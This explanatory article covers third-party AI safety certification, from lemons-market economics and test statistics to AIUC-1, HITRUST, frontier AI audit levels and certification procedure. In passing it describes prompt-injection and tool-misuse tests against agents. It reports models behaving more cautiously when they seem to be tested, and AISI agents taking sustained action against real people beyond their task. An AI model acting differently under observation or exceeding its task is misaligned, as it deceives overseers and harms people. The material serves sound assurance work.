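# Third-Party AI Safety Certification: Assessment, Renewal and the Market

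## What is third-party AI safety certification?

Third-party AI safety certification is a service in which an organisation independent of an AI developer examines a product, a model or the company itself against published criteria and issues a time-limited certificate. The idea is much older than AI. In 1894, American fire insurers founded the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories. The bureau tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported on their safety. This helped makers of good fittings distinguish themselves from inferior competitors, as Dranove and Jin (2010) explain in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

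The software company Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers customers' questions for the businesses that buy it. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page on Fin's website, lists what can go wrong with such an agent: it can expose private data, make up a company policy or change a customer's account without permission. A retailer considering Fin can watch a demonstration and type in a few hundred awkward questions, but that will reveal little about the next million conversations, some of them with people trying to trick the agent. Intercom knows far more about Fin than the retailer does, but the retailer can't rely on Intercom's word alone, since a careless seller would also call its agent safe. Intercom therefore obtained a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and now tells customers that they have "independent validation" of the safety of its systems.

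### The buyer's problem

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its example is used cars (a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one), but the reasoning also applies to AI agents.

In a hypothetical market, ten companies sell customer-service agents that look alike, but only five of the agents are safe. A safe agent is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costs its seller $70,000 to build, test and run. An unsafe one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60,000. At that price safe sellers lose $10,000 on each sale, so they leave. Once buyers realize that only unsafe agents remain, the price drops to $20,000, which still gives the unsafe sellers a profit. The safe agents are no longer sold, although each would have created $30,000 of value.

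Whether safe sellers stay in the market depends on the share of agents that are safe. If that share is q, a buyer will pay up to $20,000 + $80,000 × q, which covers a safe seller's costs only when q is at least five-eighths. If seven out of ten sellers were safe, the price would be $76,000 and all seven would stay.

Akerlof's own model gives a harsher result, in which no car sells at all. Car quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality of the cars for sale is therefore p/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of p. Nobody will pay p for that, and nobody will pay more than 2 either.

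Markets have several defences against this, including the guarantees, brand names and licensing that Akerlof lists, but each has limits. Dranove and Jin point out that warranties tend to cover narrow matters such as complete failure, and that sellers of professional services rarely offer them because customers have trouble judging the service even after receiving it. Brands depend largely on buyers' experience, and buyers learn little from experience when it is hard to trace a bad outcome to a defect in the product.

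Economists call a product with this difficulty a credence good, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. The buyer may remain unsure of its quality even after using it. For contrast, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can judge before paying, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. The standard example of a credence good is car repair, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) discuss in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. The customer can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new part or whether the mechanic fitted one.

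The safety of an AI agent is also a credence good. If a year passes without a known data leak, the retailer can't tell whether the agent is safe or has a vulnerability that nobody has found yet. The retailer also may not know how much protection it needs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish between selling too little treatment, selling too much, and charging for treatment that never took place. An AI vendor could similarly skimp on tests, load a simple question-answering bot with costly safeguards, or bill for security work that nobody did. An outsider who checks the safeguards against fixed criteria can catch inadequate testing and billing for work that wasn't done, but will do less about safeguards the buyer never needed.

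A certifier who could reliably identify safe agents would bring them back to the invented market. Buyers would pay up to $100,000 for a certified agent, so a safe seller would profit from certification at any fee below $30,000. But this depends on how reliable the certifier is. If the fee is $10,000, every seller applies, and the certifier passes all the safe agents and a quarter of the unsafe ones, then four-fifths of certified agents are safe. A buyer will pay $84,000 for one, and a safe seller makes a profit of $4,000. If the certifier instead passes half of the unsafe agents, a certified agent is worth only about $73,000 to a buyer. That is less than a safe seller's costs of $80,000, including the fee, so safe sellers leave the market again.

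The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes assessing AI systems as an open technical and policy problem, because tests often fail to measure what their designers intended and experts have reached little agreement on which risks matter most.

Even perfectly accurate certification is not worth its price in every market. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that costly certification can lower total welfare because it splits one market into a certified and an uncertified part. In the invented example, when seven of ten sellers are safe, safe agents sell without any certificate. Each safe seller will still pay $10,000 for a certificate to escape the average price, so the same agents are on sale as before, but sellers have spent $70,000 on fees for every ten sales. This calculation leaves out harm to people outside the deal, such as the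 retailer's customers, which is a large part of why people care about AI safety. The case for certification is strongest where bad products are common and the damage spreads beyond the buyer.

### Three kinds of assessor

The usual terms come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard that classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the provider checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, someone with an interest in using the product, such as a customer, checks it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in using it.

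An assessment by hired outsiders can still be a self-assessment under the ISO/IEC definitions. This would be the case if Intercom hired consultants to attack Fin and controlled their work. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition doesn't depend on who pays, so a developer can choose and pay its assessor and still receive a third-party assessment. A regulator that enforces product law counts as a second party because it represents the interests of users.

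Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, say that a supplier's declaration based on its own assessment is generally enough where a failure would do little harm, or where the authorities can penalise suppliers for bad products and remove those products from the market. Customers can assess a product with their own use in mind, but it is wasteful for a thousand of them to run the same tests, and a small retailer may have nobody able to run them. A third party can do the work once and let every buyer use the result.

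### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation, licensing

People use these words loosely in debates about AI, often as if they were synonyms. They refer to different acts with different results.

| Activity | What it establishes | Who carries it out | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What a model or system does under test | Developer, customer or outside laboratory | Test results |
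| Audit | How far the evidence meets set criteria | Developer, customer or outside auditor | A report |
| Certification | That a defined thing meets the criteria for a defined period | Certifier | A certificate |
| Accreditation | That a certifier is competent and impartial | Accreditation body | Formal recognition of the certifier |
| Government licensing | That a company may sell or operate | Public authority | Legal permission |

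An evaluation might consist of several hundred attempts to make Fin reveal another customer's address, of which perhaps three succeed. Somebody then has to compare that number with a criterion to decide whether it is acceptable. Carnahan and Phelps stress that testing (the term for evaluation in standards work) includes no formal statement that the product meets its requirements, though it can supply the grounds for one. An audit goes further by comparing records, test results and interviews with the criteria, but it too can end with only a report. Only certification adds a decision and a public statement for which the certifier is answerable.

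A legal duty to undergo an audit is different from a certificate that a company chooses to buy. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies in the United States to file audited financial statements every year, but they don't receive a certificate of good management for doing so. In the 1890s, by contrast, makers of electrical fittings chose to go to the fire insurers' bureau because a good report helped them sell. An AI law can likewise require an audit without creating a certificate, and a market for certificates can develop without such a law.

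### Who does what

The scheme owner writes the criteria and the rules for applying them. A testing laboratory runs evaluations and reports the results. The certifier weighs all the evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. The developer lets assessors inspect its product and records, and corrects any nonconformity, meaning a requirement they find unmet. The buyer has to judge whether the certificate covers the intended use.

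The accreditation body exists because a certificate is itself a credence good. A retailer can check neither Intercom's testing nor the certifier's, so the accreditation body assesses the certifier. A later section examines the results.

One organisation can hold several of these roles, and AI schemes divide them differently. Under AIUC-1, the audit firm Sensiba evaluates the evidence and writes an audit report for AIUC, the company behind the standard, which issues the certificate. At IEEE, an engineering association with a certification scheme for AI ethics, an assessor helps the developer understand the criteria and comments on its evidence, then a separate certifier reviews the file and makes the decision. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a scheme owner may also act as certifier. This arrangement is quick to set up, but it removes an outside check because the same organisation writes and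 applies the criteria.

The scheme owner's choice of criteria limits what everybody else can achieve. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose criteria cover the safety of the cord but not the heating element. However careful the laboratory is, its certificate can't show that the pot is safe. For AI, there is less agreement about what the criteria need to cover. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report from a working group of academics and industry specialists, cites a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI. It argues that governments should say what certification is meant to achieve, because standards committees lack the democratic standing to decide it and because buyers can't compare certificates that have different aims. The first argument is sound within limits, but a buyer who only wants to know whether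 an agent leaks data can get a useful answer before a government defines responsible AI.

### Three things a certifier can certify

A certificate may cover a company's management system, meaning how it organises its work to meet its objectives. This includes who is responsible for a risk, what staff write down and how they review mistakes. The main AI example is the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes how accredited certifiers audit companies against it.

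Certification may instead concern a particular product that customers use, as AIUC-1 does. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025), a public register entry for another seller of customer-service agents, states that the standard applies to "a specific AI system or product".

Certification may also cover the safety practices of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The assessor would look at how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities, protects them from theft and decides whether to release them. Most schemes of this kind are proposals, such as frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts would examine those practices directly. A product certificate could not replace this assessment, if only because some of the risk comes from models that the company runs internally and never sells.

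The Schwartz Reisman Institute report warns that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates. A company can earn a management-system certificate for recording and reviewing risks properly and still ship an agent that gives away account details, because no auditor tested that agent. Conversely, an agent that passed its tests in March may come from a company with no procedure for noticing that an update in June broke something. The report recommends joint certificates for this reason. Testing misses a good deal about an AI product, so a certifier also needs to know how the company handles surprises, but the risks depend so heavily on how the product is used that an audit of the company alone is too general. Intercom reports holding both types of certificate, under ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.

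### What a certificate does not promise

A certificate is a statement that someone found certain requirements were met. The ISO/IEC standard notes that such a statement alone gives no contractual or legal guarantee. Fin's glossary page likewise describes the AIUC-1 certificate as assurance and disclaims any blanket guarantee. That is more careful than Intercom's announcement, which calls its systems "safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready". If a certified agent leaks a customer's data, the certificate alone entitles the retailer to nothing. A warranty, by contrast, moves some of the loss onto whoever gave it. Armilla AI, which verifies AI systems, sells warranties on measures such as a model's performance and fairness, with reinsurance companies as partners.

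A certificate applies only to its scope, which is the exact product, version, uses and risks it covers. Ada's register entry lists the company's name, the version of the standard and a date, July 22, 2025. It does not show which version of the agent the assessors saw or which tools the agent could operate at the time. A buyer would have to ask for the audit report to learn that.

A certificate is also not usually a permit to sell. Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* distinguishes bodies that only vouch for quality from bodies that can also keep a product off the market. If a private certifier refuses a certificate, the seller can still sell the product, though perhaps at a lower price. But the law can require a certificate before sale. In the United States, a device with a radio transmitter must have one, and the Federal Communications Commission lets approved private certifiers issue it.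 Large buyers can have nearly the same effect without a law. Dranove and Jin observe that many American insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals not accredited by the industry's own accrediting body.

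## What would a certifier assess?

What a certifier assesses depends on the scheme. ISO/IEC 42001 sets criteria for management, AIUC-1 sets criteria for products, and HITRUST's AI security certification covers the defences of a deployed system. Frontier AI auditing, still a proposal, would cover everything a leading AI developer does that bears on safety.

### The criteria in use

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's processes. The company must assess the risks of its AI systems and how they could affect individuals and society, and must audit its own arrangements at planned intervals. An annex lists controls for areas such as data quality, event logs and suppliers. The company picks the controls that suit its risks and must justify leaving out the rest. The standard sets no limit on how often an AI system may give a wrong answer. The company chooses its own objectives, and the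 auditor checks that it has set them, that staff follow the procedures and that somebody acts on the results.

AIUC-1 deals more directly with the product. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), reproduces the standard's July 2026 release, which has 51 active requirements in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. One reads, in full, "Implement safeguards to prevent cross-customer data exposure." Under another, the vendor must have outside experts test the agent's tool calls, the commands through which it operates other software such as a refund system. The vendor must also have a written plan, with a named owner, for made-up answers "that cause substantial customer financial loss".

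Accountability is the largest domain, with 15 requirements, most of which call for documents such as policies, plans and review records. Six of the 51 requirements call for tests by outsiders, covering deliberate attacks, harmful answers, off-topic answers, made-up answers, misuse of tools and risks specific to the agent.

The society domain has only two requirements, on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For both, the main evidence is test results from the underlying model's developer. This is sensible because a company selling a customer-service agent is badly placed to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. But the certificate may then rest on the model developer's assessment of its own product for the gravest risks. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns buyers that documents alone can satisfy some requirements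 in the safety and society domains, and advises them to look up what testing supports each one.

HITRUST is an American organisation that writes security criteria, approves assessors and issues certificates. Its AI specification has up to 44 requirements, aimed at 13 threats such as prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions) and the poisoning of training data. A generative AI system must meet 41 to 44 of them, and a rule-based system must meet 27. Under one requirement, the company must identify threats to the system before deploying a new model, at least twice a year after that, and whenever a security incident occurs. It must also keep a register that describes each threat identified and lists the parts of the system it affects. Another requirement is to carry out security assessments, such as AI red teaming, in which testers attack the system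 to find its weaknesses.

HITRUST's assessors look for a policy, a procedure, proof that staff carry it out, measurements of how well it works and a process for dealing with problems. For red teaming, the specification suggests that the assessor check a sample of the company's security reports to confirm that the tests took place on time and led to fixes. The assessor in this example doesn't attack the system. *Robust AI System Security Assurance*, a HITRUST product page, contrasts the company's certification with ISO/IEC 42001: "Governance shows intent; HITRUST proves AI systems are secure in practice." "Proves" is too strong, partly because HITRUST allows for some deficiencies, so a company can earn the certificate without fully implementing every requirement.

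The specification also leaves out ethics, transparency, AI privacy and security weaknesses unrelated to AI. It omits those weaknesses because companies originally had to combine the AI assessment with one of HITRUST's general security assessments. HITRUST's product page now also lists the AI certificate on its own, so a buyer shown a stand-alone certificate should ask who checked the rest of the system.

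Scheme owners are still widening their criteria. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, announced a joint certification in October 2026. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

### From a requirement to a decision

A retailer's AI customer-service agent might tell one customer another customer's home address. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to have controls against this. The vendor could install a filter that scans each reply for addresses and phone numbers before the customer sees it, and give the agent a login that opens only the records of the customer it is talking to.

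The auditor then needs evidence that the controls exist. myctrl.tools' *Prevent PII leakage*, an unofficial copy of the requirement on personal data, lists as typical evidence a screenshot of the code that filters messages, or of the settings that strip personal details from logs. Sensiba, the audit firm, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs. A screenshot shows that a filter existed when it was taken, but not whether the filter catches an address written out in words or translated into Portuguese. HITRUST has a similar requirement for filtering output, for which the assessor looks for the company's own reviews, tests or audits confirming that the system censors sensitive data.

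The next step is to test the agent itself. A tester could log in as one customer and ask for another's address, claim to be the other customer's husband, or upload a document with a hidden instruction to print recent orders. AIUC gives a similar example of an agent that might issue a refund without permission. In that case, an outside tester tries to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions beyond its remit.

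Finally, somebody has to decide how many leaks an agent can have and still pass. The text of AIUC-1 contains no numerical pass mark. AIUC says the report in its refund example records the acceptance criteria, findings, fixes, retest and remaining risk. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so it could hold every agent to the same internal mark, but a buyer would have to read the report to find out.

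Suppose the pass mark is no leaks in 1,000 attempts, and the agent leaks three times. The vendor responds to this nonconformity by restricting what the agent's login can access, and the agent passes when the testers make 1,000 new attempts without a leak. An agent that leaks on average in one attempt out of 200 has less than a 1% chance of passing such a test. But one that leaks in one attempt out of 1,000 will pass 37% of the time, and if its vendor may try three times without changing anything, the chance of at least one pass rises to 75%. A report should therefore give the number of failed rounds as well as the final score. The retest also needs fresh prompts, because a vendor can block three known prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

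The result applies only to the agent as tested. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. The buyer can also remove a safeguard after testing. If the retailer connects the certified agent to its order database with an administrator's login, the agent is no longer limited by the narrow permission that stopped the leaks. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates don't show that a particular deployment is properly configured.

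### What a clean test run can prove

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its conversations. If n test conversations are independent of one another and resemble real ones, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually consider a result surprising if its chance is below 5%, so solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the largest failure rate at which a clean run would not be surprising. This 95% upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

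| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent that passes all 5,000 trials may never fail, but the test can't distinguish it from one that would expose 600 customers in a million conversations, so the bound doesn't predict how often the agent will fail.

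Real certification tests are about this size. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories for AIUC-1. If the agents had passed every test and all the tests had measured the same kind of failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.05%. But an even split across the categories would give only about 417 tests each. Passing all 417 would give an upper bound of 0.7% for that category, or up to about 7,200 failures in a million uses.

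Both assumptions behind the formula are also hard to satisfy. A tester might write 50 scenarios and have a program reword each one 100 times. If all the rewordings of a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the 5,000 tests contain little more information than 50, and the bound is closer to 6% than to 0.06%. Test conversations can also differ from real ones in language, length or subject. For example, passing a thousand tests with polite questions in English is little evidence that a system can handle an angry customer who switches to Polish mid-conversation.

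Three million automated trials would cost only $30,000 at an assumed cent each. It is harder to write three million conversations that really differ, and then to mark them. If an automatic marker wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, people have 3,000 false alarms to read. If it misses half of the leaks, the true bound is twice as high. For rare failures, logs of real use will often be a better source than more invented conversations, although the failures in them have already happened to real customers.

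### When attackers choose the input

The formula applies to a customer who stumbles on a failure by chance, but an attacker searches for one. If a single odd string of characters makes the agent print its customer list, random tests would almost certainly miss it, and the measured failure rate would be zero. An attacker who finds the string can use it every time and post it online for others. The danger then depends on the worst input anyone can find, and no number of random tests can put a limit on how harmful that input is.

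Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying many times. If each new attempt has a 0.06% chance of success, someone who makes 5,000 attempts has a 95% chance of causing at least one leak. This is the reverse of the calculation used to get the upper bound.

Adversarial tests are a better guide because the testers search as attackers do. But a failed search only shows that people with certain skills, tools and access found nothing in a certain time, which can't be converted into a failure rate. A useful report would therefore include how long the testers spent and what they could see, not just how many prompts they ran, so that a buyer can compare their effort with that of a plausible attacker.

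For some risks, a certifier can learn more from an agent's permissions than from its answers. If the agent can open only the current customer's record, no prompt can make it reveal another customer's address unless the permission system has a flaw, and security engineers have long experience of testing such systems. AIUC-1 includes controls of this kind, such as limits on data access and caps on transactions. An agent that can refund no more than $50 a day without human approval can still be tricked, but the loss is limited. Certifiers therefore have good reason to inspect controls as well as run tests. Permissions help less when the harm comes from what the agent says. No permission setting will stop an agent from giving dangerous medical advice, so the certifier has to rely on filters and tests for that risk.

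### Auditing a frontier developer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security. The experts would also compare each developer's systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. To do this, they would have deep but secure access to information that the developer doesn't publish.

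The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse**, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack.
- **Unintended behaviour**, such as an agent deleting important files.
- **Information security**, including theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.
- **Harms that emerge from people's relationships with AI**, such as emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to look at the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might examine the flagship chatbot and never hear of a more capable model that staff use internally with fewer restrictions. The tested settings might differ from the ones in use. A model that behaves well in a single chat might do harm once it can chain dozens of tool calls. And a company might guard its public product carefully but protect the weights poorly, so that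 a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards.

A certifier would assess governance and computing hardware as well as models. Governance includes who can approve a release and whether staff cut corners under pressure. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power. If a company can't account for how its chips were used during some period, it may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed.

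The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
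| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's inner workings; safety records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including weights; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring tools or hardware; collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Wholly new methods of evasion |

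At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. The auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, along with glaring gaps between policies and documents. An auditor would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would be weak evidence about the company's other models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at this level.

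An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own evaluations, interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. This is enough to expose a company that has been careless or has published only its best results. The auditor still has to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the parts it sampled resemble the rest.

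AAL-3 largely removes those assumptions. Everything the company does falls within the audit unless there is a reason to exclude it, and several audit organisations follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They could detect most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical outsider would not rely on such an audit when the stakes are extremely high. AAL-4 is for that case, and is supposed to withstand a rich and determined cheat by using separate audit teams, tamper-evident records from the chips and rewards for whistleblowers. One possible use is verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

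Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. These dates look optimistic. In September 2026, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Several contributors to the proposal also work for organisations that assess AI, including AIUC, METR and UL Solutions, which would gain from demand for audits. That is no reason to dismiss the levels, because Brundage and colleagues are unusually frank about what an audit at each level would miss.

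The lack of agreed standards is a bigger obstacle to certification than to auditing, because an auditor can describe what it found and leave readers to judge, while a certifier needs criteria that a company can fail. Nobody has agreed on such criteria for many of a frontier developer's decisions. If a certifier can only assess a developer against the developer's own safety policy, a developer with a vague policy will pass more easily than one with a strict policy.

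### How much assessors get to see

Brundage and colleagues write that most outside evaluators in late 2025 had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model questions and read the answers, as any customer can. They argue that auditors often need more. An auditor has to test the model with its safeguards switched off to find out how bad a failure could be, and examining the model's internal activity helps to show whether it is deliberately underperforming.

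Developers have good reason to hesitate before giving auditors access, since model weights are valuable and could be stolen from an auditor's computer. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, where a small team reads sensitive files in an isolated environment and takes no part in decisions that could benefit from them. They also want testing environments that the developer can't observe, so that it can't prepare its model for the tests. The software organisation OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, to try out a way of protecting both the developer's and the auditor's confidential information, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors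 do.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko asked two observers about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million files gets no further than one with none, and needs "access to people, primarily". But Chiodo also fears that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will become too friendly to criticise anybody there. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

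Critics also object to Anthropic's plan to remove sensitive material from what the evaluators publish. Amodei has ruled out removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards replies that decisions about what to remove will still be political and commercial. The auditor could partly address this by stating publicly how much the company removed and whether the removals change the auditor's conclusions.

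### How tests can mislead

Better access won't help much if the tests are misleading. A tester who asks an agent each question only once can miss how much its answers vary. An agent that is right 97% of the time, and makes errors at random, will answer the same question correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time.

If a prompt makes an agent leak data one time in ten, a tester who tries it once will miss the leak 90% of the time, and one who tries it ten times will still miss it 35% of the time. A certifier therefore has to divide its tests between new prompts and repeats of old ones, and readers can't tell from a total of 5,000 tests how many were repeats.

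Another problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment in which researchers kept the tasks the same but varied who the model seemed to be talking to. When the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical, though the average effects were small. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer show this, and Steinhardt said the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

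For certification, the size of a small average effect may matter less than how the effect is distributed across cases. If a model is slightly more careful with everyone who looks like a tester, an ordinary failure rate will be slightly too low. If it is much more careful in a few dangerous cases, the test could miss the behaviour the certifier wanted to find. Transluce's averages don't show which is closer to the truth.

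In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC warned that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect the steps it actually took. It prefers records of the data an agent retrieved, the tools it used, the permissions it exercised and the human approvals it received. This is sound advice for a refund agent, because an unauthorised refund appears in the payment records whatever the agent was thinking. Records are harder to interpret when an agent takes a series of harmless-looking steps towards a harmful end, so monitoring has to cover the whole sequence of actions and its consequences, as AIUC also recommends.

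Auditors disagree about what to do when a model behaves differently under test. Chiodo says that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and wants to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reading random samples of real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, but about different stages. Before release there are no real conversations to sample, so a certifier has to rely on tests. Once an agent is in use, the certifier can sample its real work to check whether it behaves as it did under test, if customers' privacy allows an outsider to read the samples.

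Another response is to make tests more realistic, so that a model has fewer cues that it is being tested, but this can be dangerous. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations in 2026, the testers gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what AISI changed before resuming most of its work in the autumn: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of test design. A certifier testing powerful agents under realistic conditions will need similar precautions, which require quite different skills from checking a company's policies.

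## What happens between submission and an issued certificate?

Two international standards set out most of the procedure. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 to bodies that certify management systems. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021) from IAS, an American accreditation body, goes through that standard clause by clause. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (2017) is a national edition identical to ISO/IEC 17021-1.

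ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers that audit companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, and schemes for AI products can also incorporate it (ISO, 2025). It sets requirements for auditors' technical competence and for conflicts of interest (ISO/IEC, 2025). One annex has binding rules on audit time, and another offers a template for the certificate. BSI, the British standards body, presented the standard as a way for companies to find auditors "with standardized competencies and sufficient rigour". Accreditation bodies hold certifiers to it. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the form India's accreditation body uses to review a certifier's paperwork, has the new requirements in red type.

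These standards describe the route to a certificate. An audit required by law may include some of the same steps but end with a report instead of a certificate. The full route has about a dozen steps, though schemes merge some and reorder others.

| Step | Who acts | What changes hands | What can stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry and conflict check | Certifier | Details of owners, advisers and past jobs | A conflict that the certifier can't remove |
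| Application | Developer | Description of the product and company | Missing information |
| Agreement on scope | Developer and certifier | A written scope | Disagreement, or a certifier without the right skills |
| Contract and access terms | Developer and certifier | A signed agreement | Refusal of access |
| Document review | Auditors | Policies, designs and records | A company that isn't ready |
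| Technical testing | Testers | A test copy of the product | A test copy that differs from the real product |
| Interviews and audit | Auditors | Staff time, logs and samples | Evidence out of the auditors' reach |
| Findings | Auditors and testers | A list of nonconformities | Withdrawal by the developer |
| Correction and retest | Developer, then testers | An explanation of the cause and a new version | Another failure |
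| Review | Someone outside the assessment | The whole file | Gaps in the evidence |
| Decision | Certifier | A certificate, or reasons for refusal | An unmet requirement |
| Register entry | Certifier | Details of the certified product | Scheme rules that keep the entry private |

In this hypothetical example, Harrow Software sells an agent that online shops use to handle refund requests. It wants a product certificate, so it approaches a certifier called Northgate.

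### From enquiry to contract

Northgate first has to check that it can judge Harrow impartially. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier can't certify a product that it designs, makes, distributes or maintains, and can't act as a consultant to its clients. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars certifiers from selling management-system advice to anyone. If a consultancy with links to the certifier has advised a company, the recognised remedy is to wait two years before certifying that company. Some conflicts can't be resolved by waiting. For example, a certifier must turn away its own wholly owned subsidiary.

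The rule for individual staff in IAS's checklist is looser, because the certifier chooses how long people must wait before they review a product they once advised on. That leaves a lot to its judgment in a field as small as AI testing, where someone who is good at attacking agents may recently have helped build one. One of Northgate's testers helped Harrow connect its agent to a payment system last year, so Northgate keeps her off the Harrow assessment.

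Harrow applies on September 14, 2026. Its application lists version 4.2 of the agent, its underlying language model, and four tools that let the agent look up an order, issue a refund, pass a customer to a human and change the bank account that receives a refund. Harrow asks for a certificate that covers English and Spanish. An applicant for a management-system certificate must also disclose who has advised it and which outsourced work affects its compliance.

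Northgate now has to confirm that it has enough information, that both sides understand the criteria the same way, and that it has the skills and equipment for the work. If it lacks any necessary competence, it must decline. If it has never certified this type of product, it must record why it believes it can do so now. Since AI agents are new to most certifiers, a buyer could learn a good deal from that record, but the certifier has no duty to publish it. Northgate can't turn Harrow away for being small or for not belonging to a trade association.

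Harrow and Northgate negotiate the scope. Harrow wants the certificate to cover "customer-service AI", a phrase its sales staff could use for everything it sells, but Northgate insists on one named agent. Harrow also leaves out the tool for changing bank accounts, because few shops use it and testing it would take another two weeks. Leaving it out is legitimate as long as buyers can see the exclusion on the certificate.

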